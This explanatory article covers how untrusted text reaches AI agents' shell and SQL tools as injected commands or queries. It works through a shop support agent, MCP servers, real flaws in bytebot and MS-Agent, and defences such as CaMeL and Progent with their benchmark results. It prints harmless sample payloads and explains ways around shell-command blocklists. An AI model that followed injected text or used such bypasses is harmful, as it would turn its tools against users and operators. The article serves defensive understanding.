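# Command and SQL injection through AI agents' command and database tools, and the privileges those tools run with

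## Agents, tools and injection: the background

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and calls tools to carry out a task. A tool is ordinary code that does something the model cannot do by producing text, such as searching a directory, sending an email or looking up an order. Many tools pass their work to a second program that has its own language. This is often a shell (the program that reads typed commands and starts other programs) or a database that takes queries in SQL, the standard query language.

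Injection is an old flaw that arises when a program builds a command or query partly from untrusted text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote that SQL injection was nearly 30 years old. Agents create a new route for injection because they read untrusted text as part of their work and then fill in values for their tools.

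For example, a shop might have a support agent that reads customers' tickets and drafts replies. Anyone can open a ticket. The agent has two tools. `find_log(name)` is an exec tool, meaning a tool whose last step is to start a program or shell command. It runs grep, a standard search program, to look for a customer's name in the shop's logs. `run_sql(query)` is an SQL tool, meaning a tool whose last step is to send a query to a database, in this case the shop's.

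### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a customer named Ortiz writes that a parcel never came. The shop's developer has already written a description of each tool: its name, a sentence on what it does, and a schema, which lists the values the tool takes and their types. For `find_log` it might look like this:

```
{ "name": "find_log",
  "description": "Search the shop's logs for a customer's name",
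  "inputSchema": { "type": "object",
                   "properties": { "name": { "type": "string" } },
                   "required": ["name"] } }
```

The application sends these descriptions to the model along with the ticket. If the model picks `find_log`, its output is a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in its values, the tool arguments:

```
{ "name": "find_log", "arguments": { "name": "Ortiz" } }
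```

So far nothing has happened outside the model. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application's code extracts the argument from the request, runs `find_log`, and sends grep's output back to the model. The request's exact fields vary a little between systems. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists an identifier, a name and an input, and the application uses the identifier to match each result to its request. The model may then answer the customer or request another tool, and the application repeats the loop until the model stops requesting tools.

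The model receives the tool's schema and results, as Anthropic explains, but never its code, so its input doesn't show whether the tool will pass "Ortiz" as one item in a list or insert it into the middle of a shell command. Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers. The developer's application runs most others, including the bash tool, which executes shell commands and for which Anthropic supplies only the schema. Those commands run wherever the developer put the application, with whatever rights it has there.

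`find_log` uses a function in its code to start grep. Security researchers call such a function a sink, the place in a tool's code where a value takes effect. In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) count `child_process.exec` in JavaScript and `subprocess.run` in Python among the sinks for commands. The sink in `run_sql` is the function that sends the query to the database.

### What an MCP server adds

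In the simplest arrangement, one developer writes both the agent and its tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, lets different people write them. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents over MCP. The agent's application connects to the server as a client and sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns names, descriptions and schemas like the one above. When the model picks a tool, the application sends a `tools/call` request with the arguments, and the server runs its own code and returns the result.

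The shop could therefore plug in a log-search server that a stranger published last month. Many people do something similar. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main development kits when they announced the version of 28 July 2026. Sun and colleagues found 39,884 open-source server repositories to scan.

The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires servers to validate all tool inputs and recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. Its sample tool `execute_sql`, however, defines the query only as a "string" with the description "The SQL query to execute", so any SQL query would pass a check against that schema. Sun and colleagues observe that the protocol fixes the format of a call without enforcing any privilege boundary, that servers often run with direct access to local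 files, processes and the network, and that in practice the agent becomes responsible for making arguments safe. But the agent's side cannot see the server's code, so a value can reach a sink unchecked.

### How a value turns into grammar

A program often builds a shell command or an SQL query by joining fixed text to a value and passing the whole string to an interpreter. The programmer expects the value to be only data, but the interpreter parses the string as one piece and treats any character in the value that has a grammatical role as syntax. MITRE's *CWE-74* defines injection as building a command or record from outside input without neutralising elements that change how the next component parses it. CWE is the public catalogue of types of weakness in software and hardware, and its companion, CVE, is the public register of individual vulnerabilities in particular products.

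Here is `find_log` with a shell in the middle:

```
fixed text:   grep -r VALUE
value:        Ortiz; echo hello
command:      grep -r Ortiz; echo hello
```

In a shell, a semicolon ends one command and begins the next. In this example of command injection, the shell runs the search and then runs `echo`, which prints "hello".

A more careful programmer drops the shell and passes the command as an argument array, a list of separate strings that no shell parses:

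```
fixed list:   ["grep", "-r", VALUE]
value:        --version
command:      ["grep", "-r", "--version"]
```

A semicolon would now do nothing, but grep treats a string that starts with a hyphen as an option. Given `--version`, it prints its version number instead of searching. This is argument injection, and it can get past a filter that stops command injection. MITRE gives the example of a check that allows only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens in a file name. The check blocks shell separators but allows a name that starts with a hyphen, which can make a directory listing include every subdirectory.

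For the database, imagine a narrower tool than `run_sql`, one that looks up a single order by number:

```
fixed text:   SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = VALUE
value:        4417 OR id = 4418
query:        SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = 4417 OR id = 4418
```

The programmer meant the query to return one order and it returns two, the second perhaps somebody else's. This is SQL injection.

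In 2006 Su and Wassermann's *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* gave the first formal definition of the attack, based on the query's grammar. The definition depends on whether each piece of outside input has its own node in the finished query's parse tree, meaning a node whose leaves are exactly that piece. The value 4417 has one, a number. The value "4417 OR id = 4418" has none, because 4417 belongs to one comparison, "id = 4418" forms another, and the OR joins the two. A query is an attack if it parses and some piece of input either lacks such a node or has one of a kind the programmer did not permit.

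Their main example is an online store whose code escapes every single quotation mark in the input, so that no value can close a quoted string early. But one of the two values is for a numeric column, so the query puts no quotation marks around it, and an input much like the one above returns every card number in the database. The filter worked as written, but it didn't account for where in the query the value would go.

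`run_sql` fits this definition badly. The value is the entire query, so the tree has a node that covers it exactly, the root. If the programmer permits complete statements as input, every query is permitted and none counts as an injection. Similarly, Sun and colleagues do not call a shell tool vulnerable if its purpose is to run arbitrary commands. That seems right as a definition, but a ticket that steers the model into writing a bad query does the shop the same harm whether or not it counts as injection. How much harm depends heavily on what the database lets that connection do.

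### Privileges, and whose they are

An operating system runs each process (a running program) under an account. When the process opens a file, the system checks that account's permissions. A process normally passes its account on to any program it starts, so grep runs with the rights of `find_log`, and so does an injected `echo`. Databases work similarly. A connection logs in under a database role, which is an account with a set of permissions, and the database checks each statement against those permissions.

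Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call the entity that holds such permissions a principal. For `run_sql`, the principal is the shop's database role. The customer who wrote the ticket is not a principal in that database, and the database cannot determine which parts of a query came from the customer because, as Su and Wassermann note, a finished query carries no information about where its characters came from. In Su and Wassermann's example, an online store's code logs in to the database as "manager", so queries containing any visitor's input run with the manager's rights. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe the same arrangement with a language model. Their chatbot's database connection is allowed to access every table and run any kind of statement, while the attacker is only a visitor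 to the website.

The standard remedy, least privilege, is also in the 1975 paper, as one of eight design principles. Saltzer and Schroeder write that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job," mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or an error. They add that it reduces interactions between privileged programs, so improper uses are less likely to arise and an auditor has fewer programs to examine when one does. Much of the principle's appeal for agents is that nobody has to foresee the particular attack. `find_log` needs to read log files, and `run_sql` needs to read orders and deliveries. A support ticket is unlikely to require deleting a table.

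Least privilege has a limit, though, which *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates with a case that involved no injection. About eleven years earlier, Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, offered its customers a compiler. A user could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory, where the company's billing records were stored. A user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

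Hardy discusses who was to blame, which is hard to settle. The code that wrote the output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone granted the licence. To notice that, someone would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file. Checking the file name would not have solved the problem, because the directory had no name yet when the programmers wrote the code, it held other sensitive files, and some users might have been entitled to write there. The problem arose because the compiler held authority from both its licence and the user who invoked it, and had no way to mark which it was using for a given file. Such a program is called a confused deputy. It has rights of its own, and someone who lacks those rights induces it to use them.

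Hardy's solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object it names. A user would give the compiler a ticket for the debugging file instead of typing its name, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no ticket for it. Agents' tools mostly still use names, and both of the shop's tools take a plain string. The MCP specification warns about this for the identifiers, or handles, that a server issues for things like shopping baskets and that the model passes back in later calls. For a server that authenticates its callers, the specification says that "a handle is a name, not a capability", and that the server should check the caller's authorisation every time.

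The support agent is a deputy in Hardy's sense. Its tools hold the shop's rights, and their arguments come from a model that has just read a customer's words. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the model usually carries an outsider's influence to a sink that was already unsafe, sometimes as a confused deputy, rather than creating the underlying flaw. David C goes further and argues that language models are "inherently confusable" because they have no internal boundary between instructions and data, so a developer can reduce the risk but never remove it. The article repeats a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For the shop, this would mean that an agent reading Ortiz's ticket could see only Ortiz's orders. The shop cannot currently apply the rule because `run_sql` uses one database role for every ticket.

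An attack on the shop therefore depends on four things: outside text, a tool argument, an interpreter and the tool's privileges. A ticket has to influence the argument, often by prompt injection (text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction). A shell, a command-line program or a database then interprets the argument, and whatever it runs has the tool's privileges. A defense at one of these points can stop one attack but not another. For example, an argument array makes the semicolon in "Ortiz; echo hello" harmless, but it doesn't prevent a well-formed search for another customer's name.

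## How outside text becomes a tool argument

The simplest route is a chat box. An outsider types a message, the application passes it to the model, and the model uses it to fill in a tool argument. If the message contains text that the model follows against the developer's wishes, the attack is a direct prompt injection. Sometimes an ordinary request is enough. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a documented case in which a public chatbot looked up orders by number. An outsider asked in plain English for the contact details on an order, the chatbot passed the number to its lookup function, and the reply contained another customer's email address. The function received only well-formed order numbers, but it never checked who was asking.

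In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts text in something the agent reads while working for somebody else, such as a file, a web page or a ticket. The person who gave the agent its task means no harm and may never see the text. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an example from the security company Snyk, in which the text is in a file in a code repository. A developer points a coding assistant to the file and asks for a routine list of cloud storage, and the text leads the model to add a command to its tool call. The vulnerable MCP server in such a case often runs on the developer's own machine, where the attacker can't connect to it but can still exploit it by getting the model to read the text.

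*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, traces the problem to the protocol, which enforces no boundary between instructions and the data that tools fetch from files, web pages and database records. David C argues that models have no such boundary inside them. If so, a protocol probably could not enforce one on its own.

In stored prompt injection, an outsider gets text into a database record, and an agent reads it later, perhaps in another person's session. In the study of prompt-to-SQL attacks that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian draw on, a planted record could make a jobs chatbot tell later visitors that there were no vacancies. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also outline a version in which a forged web request saves a false fact in an assistant's long-term memory, where it has no effect until the model retrieves it. Anyone who investigates only the session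 in which the harm occurred will find an ordinary request from a user who did not plant the text.

### One ticket, followed through

Ortiz's ticket takes the indirect route. The model reads it and copies the customer's name into a call to `find_log` to get the logs. If Ortiz signed the ticket "Ortiz; echo hello", a model that copies accurately will produce exactly the argument that made the shell print "hello" in the earlier example. It does this while carrying out the shop's task, without following any instruction from Ortiz.

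Prompt injection gives Ortiz more options. A sentence in the ticket might lead the model to search for a different name, or to send a query through `run_sql` that the reply didn't require. The shop may also save part of the ticket as a delivery note on the order. When the agent looks up that order a month later for another reason, the model reads the note as part of the result.

The difference between copying and steering matters for defences, because a filter that looks for instructions has nothing to find in a strange surname.

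An outsider also has more room to steer an agent when the user's request leaves more open. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AutoDojo* using AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while hostile text sits in their data. They grouped the tasks by how much the user had specified. With no defence, a fixed injection succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, in 43.3% of cases where the user named the action and all its details. The rate was 63.9% where the agent had to find some details in outside content, and 87.5% where outside content determined the action itself, as it would for a request like "Deal with this ticket". The rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the same order.

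### What the schema checks

The schema for `find_log` requires `name` to be a string. "Ortiz", "Ortiz; echo hello" and "--version" are all strings, so all three pass. The schema doesn't specify whether the tool will put the value into a shell string, an argument array or a query.

Developers can write tighter schemas than this. JSON Schema, the notation MCP tools use, can express patterns and lists of permitted values. If a tool takes an order number, its developer can require an integer, so that "4417 OR id = 4418" fails the check. Names are harder to restrict because real ones contain spaces, apostrophes and hyphens. Even a valid integer can be somebody else's order number, as the chatbot case shows.

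Few tool descriptions give the model much warning either. For *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected the descriptions of 1,856 tools from 100 MCP servers. Every tool had an input schema, but only 7.00% of the tool descriptions and 1.83% of the parameter descriptions mentioned any security restriction. One tool for converting web pages took a `url` of type string, described as the "URL of the webpage to convert", and its code fetched internal addresses as well as public ones.

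### A general model and its test

In their August 2026 paper, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian generalise from cases like these to what they call LLM-mediated web attacks. In these attacks, an outsider's text enters an application, the model turns it into something structured (a query, a command, a web address, a piece of HTML), and the application passes the result to an older component that treats it as trusted. They describe eight variants, one for each type of classic flaw in the older component. Five, including SQL injection and command injection, are based on documented cases, and they constructed the other three by analogy.

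The tests covered only one variant, server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to send a request to an address the outsider can't reach. So the results show how models fill in a dangerous argument, but they aren't direct evidence about shells or databases.

The test application, TicketOracle, answers questions about concerts. Its assistant has one tool, which fetches the contents of a web address. The same server runs an administrative interface that accepts connections only from the server itself, so the assistant's tool can reach it but an outsider can't. The attacker can chat with the assistant and post concert reviews. In four scenarios, the attacker directly asks the assistant to carry out an attack. The four attacks are probing a port on the server, reading user records, changing records, and changing records through a page that returns an empty reply. In the fifth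 scenario, the attacker plants an instruction in a review, and an innocent user later asks about the concert. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian ran each scenario ten times per model in April 2026. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of ten.

| Model | Probe a port | Read records | Change records | Change records, empty reply | Planted review | Planted review, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
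| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stricter prompt included a list of permitted addresses in the developer's standing instructions, with an instruction to refuse all others. It stopped the four direct attacks on every model. But no code enforced the list, and the planted review was worded as an update to it. With this prompt, the review worked every time against Llama 3.3, up from six times in ten. The list may have given the fake update something to refer to, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

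The rows with no successful attacks for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are encouraging, but each scenario was tried only ten times, all in a single conversation. Earlier refusals can influence later ones, and Claude's refusals did get shorter as the attempts went on. Even if the attempts had been independent, ten failures would be compatible with a true success rate of about one in four. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also did not tune their prompts against particular models, but they report that simple tricks similar to those in the prompt-to-SQL study no longer worked on the newer models.

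### Can the model be the filter?

If some models refuse this consistently, a developer might hope to rely on those refusals instead of fixing the flaw. Shi, Fu and colleagues developed this idea in July 2026 in a defence called SpellSmith, which leaves the server's code unchanged. It uses a tool's name, description and schema to estimate which arguments could carry outside input into a sensitive operation. It then rewrites the description to state the risk and the kinds of input to refuse. It also adds a reflection step, in which the model reconsiders the user's request, the chosen tool and the proposed arguments before the call runs.

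The researchers work with text instead of code because repairing code can be slow and may not remove the flaw. In their sample of MCP server flaws, a repair changed 203.6 lines on average and took 37.3 days, and 4 of the 41 repairs they examined left the flaw exploitable.

The test used 792 malicious prompts based on 53 real flaws and varied their wording with ten known jailbreak strategies, which are ways of phrasing a request so that a model won't refuse it. GPT-4o was the only model tested. The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded.

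| Tool description | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning about such flaws | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning matched to the tool | 6.69% | 0.04% |

With everything switched on, one of the 792 prompts (0.13%) succeeded at least once. In the third row, a warning about the wrong flaw worked much better than a correct general warning and almost as well as a matched one, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from making the model generally more suspicious. A suspicious model may also refuse legitimate calls, but the experiment measured only attack success, so the effect on ordinary users is unknown. All the attacks came through the user's own input, and hostile text in a ticket or a file might succeed more or less often.

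Attackers can also revise their text until it works. Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo, an extension of AgentDojo, to measure this. A language model proposes an injection, is told only whether it succeeded, and revises it, for six rounds. PIGuard, a classifier that screens what the agent reads, had stopped all of the benchmark's fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the revised ones succeeded. The rate against the filter DataFilter rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, also removed harmless content that ordinary tasks needed, which cut the number of those tasks the agents completed by a quarter to a half. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which attack success against defences of this general type rose from near zero to over 90% once attackers adapted. AutoDojo does not include SpellSmith,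 so SpellSmith's 0.04% may not hold against revised attacks.

Microsoft takes the opposite position to SpellSmith's. Its researchers found two flaws in Semantic Kernel, the company's framework for building agents, that could allow a single prompt to cause code to run on the host machine. They concluded that a model is not a security boundary and told developers, "Any tool parameter the model can influence must be treated as attacker-controlled input."

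The evidence favours basing the design on Microsoft's rule, because a refusal rate depends on the model, the prompt and the attacker's patience, and the shop controls only some of these. Better descriptions don't change what `find_log` does with a bad value, but they reduce how often one reaches it, so they are still worth having, particularly for a server whose code the shop can't change.

### Tracking where a value came from

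Another group of defences limits what the text can affect rather than trying to judge the text. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It refines a two-model pattern that *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains. A privileged model plans the work and issues tool calls but never reads untrusted data directly. A quarantined model reads that data and returns values but cannot call tools. In CaMeL, the plan is a program in a restricted form of Python that a special interpreter runs. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may use it, and checks that record against a policy before passing the value to a tool.

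For the shop, the privileged model might write this plan before either model has read the ticket:

```
ticket = read_ticket(881)
name   = extract(ticket, "the customer's name")
log    = find_log(name)
reply  = draft(ticket, log)
```

A sentence in the ticket that asks for an extra query now has no effect, because the ticket can't add a line to the plan. But the ticket can still affect the contents of `name`. If the quarantined model returns "Ortiz; echo hello", the interpreter receives that value with an accurate label marking it as from a ticket. Somebody must decide in advance whether values from tickets may go to `find_log`, and the agent can't do its job unless they may. Allowing them lets the semicolon reach the tool, because the label records where a value came from, not what a shell would do with it.

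*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested related attacks that forge data instead of giving instructions. They succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent. CaMeL's split between two models, without any tracking, reduced this to 25.0%, because the forged text could still make the quarantined model extract the wrong value. Normal tracking reduced it only to 23.1%. A strict mode, which also tracks values that influence what happens without being copied, reduced it to zero. According to the paper, complete policies are much harder to define in real settings.

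How much CaMeL reduces task completion varies widely between tests. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) gives CaMeL's published result as 77% of AgentDojo tasks solved, against 84% for an undefended agent. Ma and colleagues found it the most effective of ten defences overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of five models. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. That comparison ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter, which may account for part of the gap. These results don't establish how many tasks CaMeL would prevent a particular shop's agent from completing. Some loss seems inherent in the design, however, because a plan written before anyone reads the ticket can't include a step that only the ticket reveals.

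*The LLMbda Calculus* points out that a guarantee from tracking holds only where the tracking is applied, and that designers often relax it on purpose to keep a system usable. These exceptions are hard to audit, though reviewers need to examine them most.

### Limiting which calls the agent may make

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put the control at the tool call. Progent is a layer between the agent and its tools that checks every call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments, including exact values and patterns. For Ortiz's ticket the rules might be:

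```
allow read_ticket when id == 881
allow find_log    when name == "Ortiz"
```

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, including `run_sql`, and returns an error message so that the agent can try something else. Ordinary code checks the calls without using a model.

In Progent, a model writes the policy that determines which tool calls are allowed. It drafts the first version from the user's request alone, before any outside text arrives, and may propose changes as tool results come in. Because those results may be hostile, a new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows nothing the old one didn't. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, checks this by searching each tool for arguments that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If it finds any, the change needs approval. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of changes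 needed approval.

With GPT-4o, 39.9% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and 1.0% against one with Progent. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs, every policy expansion was approved automatically to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, the AgentDojo rate fell to zero. Singh and Srinivasa report that Progent lowered task completion from 79.4% to 76.3% when there was no attack. Under attack, completion rose from 54.0% to 61.3%, since agents that aren't hijacked finish more of their work.

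Independent tests gave broadly similar results. Ma and colleagues measured a loss of up to 7 points. AutoDojo's revised attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 52.4% with no defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reported attack success rates of 4.2% before adaptation and 2.6% after, in a preliminary three-run test on an open-weight model.

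Shi, He and colleagues state that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the privileges the task needs. Injection through an argument can be such an attack. A rule that allows `find_log` with any name also allows "Ortiz; echo hello". A pattern that permits only letters and spaces would block that value, but it would also block names like O'Brien. Even a rule that permits only one exact value might fail, because the agent learns the name by reading the ticket. The model that updates the policy might copy the whole signature into the rule, including the semicolon, and a hurried employee might approve it.

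Singh and Srinivasa found a similar gap between approving a call and approving its contents. Their coding agent had to upload a status report to an approved service. A sandbox with no network access stopped every attack but also blocked the legitimate uploads. Letting a separate program on the host deliver requests to the approved service restored the uploads, but it also let through attacks that added a secret to the report. They then blocked any request containing a complete line from a sensitive file. This stopped the attacks in their pilot, but in a larger set of tasks two attacks got past the check by sending the secret value without the rest of its line.

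### Successors in 2026

Newer systems are mostly designed to keep the protection while letting agents complete some of the tasks it had prevented. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) presents TACIT, which uses a programming language's type system to track what each piece of code may do and doesn't need to split the planner from the executor. On AgentDojo, it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL and blocked all but one injection. In the exception, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews that mentioned the attacker's hotel, which the benchmark counted as a successful attack.

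ROPE, by Ma and other researchers, allows a sensitive argument only when its value traces back to the user. In the AutoDojo tests, it reduced task completion by at most 7 points.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, delay the decision to allow a tool call until just before the tool runs, when the actual arguments are available. PACE freezes the call, matches each argument against a record of where earlier values came from, and compares the call's effects with a set of permissions derived only from the user's authenticated request. Text that the model generates can't widen those permissions. Across eight benchmarks and three families of models, PACE had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. It reduced task completion by at most three points. Li and colleagues prove their guarantees for a strict version of PACE, but all the experiments use a looser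 one that can restore a call after one of its checks has blocked it.

These designs don't suit the support agent well. ROPE and PACE both treat the user's request as the source of authority, and an employee who says "deal with this ticket" has authorised very little in particular. The agent most needs the customer's name, which comes from the outsider. The shop could take the name from the customer's account record instead of the ticket, but Ortiz typed it there too. Unless the shop gives up searching by name, some of Ortiz's text will therefore reach `find_log` under any of these defences, so the tool's own code has to make it harmless.

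## Command injection: values placed inside shell strings and evaluated code

Suppose the shop's developer wrote the core of `find_log` in Python like this:

```
subprocess.run("grep -r " + name, shell=True)
```

The plus sign joins the customer's name to the fixed text, and `shell=True` makes Python pass the result to a shell. JavaScript's `child_process.exec` always starts a shell. The line works for Ortiz and most other customers, so ordinary testing probably won't reveal a problem.

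### What a shell does with a string

Shells differ in detail, but the common ones on Linux and macOS turn a string into running programs in roughly the same way.

The shell first splits the string into pieces, mostly at spaces. Some characters are separate pieces even without spaces around them. A semicolon or a new line ends a command, a vertical bar feeds one command's output to the next, and an angle bracket redirects output to a file or input from one.

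In a shell command, single quotation marks make every character between them ordinary text. Double quotation marks do the same for spaces and semicolons, but the dollar sign and the backtick keep their special meaning.

Those two characters start substitutions, in which the shell replaces part of the string with other text. It replaces `$HOME` with the path of the user's home directory. For `$(date)`, it runs the program `date` and inserts the output. If the substitution is outside quotation marks, the shell then splits the new text at spaces and expands wildcards such as `*` into file names.

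Finally, the shell removes the quotation marks, treats the first word of each command as a program to run, and passes the remaining words to that program. For the ticket signed "Ortiz; echo hello", the process looks like this:

```
string:     grep -r Ortiz; echo hello
pieces:     grep   -r   Ortiz   ;   echo   hello
command 1:  grep   -r   Ortiz
command 2:  echo   hello
```

The customer's punctuation split the developer's single command into two. Any character with a role in the shell's grammar can have a similar effect. The source code of *echo_agent 0.1.3*, a small agent library on Docs.rs, has a commented list of such characters, which includes the ampersand, dollar sign, backtick, both angle brackets, both parentheses and the newline.

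A developer who notices the problem may add double quotation marks to the fixed text, making the command `grep -r "VALUE"`. The semicolon is then harmless, but if a customer's name is `$(echo hello)`, the shell still runs `echo` and passes the output, "hello", to grep as the search term. Single quotation marks would prevent this, but an apostrophe in the value closes them. The name O'Brien would break the search, and someone who added a command after the apostrophe could get the shell to run it.

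### The same call with an argument array

The alternative is to pass a list:

```
subprocess.run(["grep", "-r", name])
```

Without `shell=True`, Python asks the operating system to start grep directly. On Linux and macOS, that request consists of a program and a list of strings, and the system copies each string unchanged into the new process. grep receives these arguments:

```
argument 1:  -r
argument 2:  Ortiz; echo hello
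```

It searches the logs for those 17 characters and probably finds nothing. `$(echo hello)` also arrives exactly as the customer typed it, and the search for O'Brien now works. No shell parses the value, so it can't run as shell code. This protection doesn't depend on recognising dangerous input, so it also covers tricks the developer has never heard of.

The array only prevents the shell from interpreting the name. grep still interprets it, so a dot matches any character and a leading hyphen makes the name an option. An array also gives no protection if the program it starts is a shell. For example, in `["sh", "-c", "grep -r " + name]`, the last item is the same joined string as before, and `sh` parses it.

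Running commands without a shell is somewhat less convenient. A developer who wants only the first ten matches can't add `| head` to the command and has to count lines in Python instead. This is probably one reason shell strings remain common, even in tools that have little to do with shells.

### A file path in bytebot

Sun and colleagues found such a tool in bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a desktop computer and has about 11,000 GitHub stars. Bytebot offers 16 MCP tools from inside a Docker container, an isolated environment that shares the host's operating system. One of them, `computer_write_file`, takes a destination path and the file's encoded contents. Its code inserts the path into shell commands and runs them with `exec`. The commands start with `sudo`, which runs what follows as the administrator, or root. The code doesn't validate or escape the path, so a path with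 the right punctuation can add a command and run it as root inside the container.

Going by the tool's description, the model and anyone who has to approve the call see only a tool that writes files. Sun and colleagues note that the flaw becomes visible only in the server's code, where the path reaches the shell command.

They also describe two obstacles for an attacker. Several of the 16 tools do similar things, so the agent may pick one without the flaw. The model may also rewrite a path that looks plainly malicious. Both obstacles make the attack less reliable, but an attacker can reword the request and try again.

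*CVE-2026-30631 Detail* (2026), a record in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), appears to describe the same flaw. According to the record, attackers can run code of their choice by passing a crafted path to `computer_write_file` in a version of bytebot from 11 September 2025. NVD published the record on 21 July 2026.

Writing a file doesn't require a shell, because programming languages have library functions that take the path as an ordinary value. If bytebot's developers used `sudo` to reach folders that the tool's own account couldn't write to, they could have started `sudo` with an argument array and passed the path as a single argument. That would have prevented command injection through the path, though the tool could still have overwritten any file that root can change.

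### When the argument is the whole command

An argument array works for `find_log` because the developer knows the program will be grep. Many agents also have a general shell tool, for which the model writes the entire command. That command has no fixed text to protect, so developers often check it before running it.

MS-Agent, ModelScope's open-source framework for building agents, checked shell commands with a function named `check_safe()`, which compared each command with a blocklist of forbidden patterns written as regular expressions. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reports in *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) that attackers could get commands past the list. An agent might pick up such a command while summarising a document or analysing someone else's code, and the shell would run it with the rights of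 the MS-Agent process. CERT/CC notified ModelScope on 15 January 2026 and published the advisory on 2 March, having received neither a statement nor a patch. OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists version 1.6.0rc1 and all earlier versions as affected (*GHSA-4gc2-344q-r2rw*, 2026).

CERT/CC calls this command injection. MS-Agent's tool was supposed to refuse unsafe commands, so a command that gets past the check does something the developers meant to prevent. The exception that Sun and colleagues make for general shell tools therefore doesn't apply.

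According to SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in MS-Agent AI Framework Can Allow Full System Compromise*, the function had six layers of validation, and Itamar Yochpaz, who discovered the flaw, identified three ways around them.

One relies on how the shell parses text. A regular expression examines the characters before the shell has removed quotation marks and made substitutions, so the text it checks can differ from the command that runs. Suppose a filter forbids the word `echo`. The following line doesn't contain that word, but the shell removes the empty quotation marks and prints "hello":

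```
ec""ho hello
```

Another way around the filter is to use an interpreter it allows. If it allows Python, an attacker can put the harmful step in a Python program, where patterns written for shell commands are unlikely to match. The last way is to send data out through permitted network programs. The filter parses the command correctly, but the list allows a program that can do more than the list's author intended.

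*GuardFall Flaw Hits 10 of 11 Popular Open-Source AI Agents* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the security company Adversa AI found a gap in the command filtering of ten of the eleven agents it examined. GitHub's Copilot CLI used a more elaborate check that parsed each command and classified it as read-only or able to write. Certain substitutions in the bash shell could hide a command inside one that the check had classified as read-only (CERT.hr, *CVE-2026-29783*). GitHub fixed the flaw in version 0.0.423.

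An allowlist, which lists what is permitted and refuses or asks about everything else, is more likely to work. Docker's *Shell Tool* documents one for the company's own agent. The tool labels each command safe, destructive or unknown, and the user picks a mode for handling them. In `balanced` mode, the agent runs safe commands and asks the user about the others. In `restricted` mode, meant for unattended runs, it refuses the others instead of asking. The allowlist never treats a command as safe if it contains a semicolon, a vertical bar or a command substitution. The tool also labels a command unknown if a substitution could hide a forbidden option, so it doesn't have to determine what a complicated command would do.

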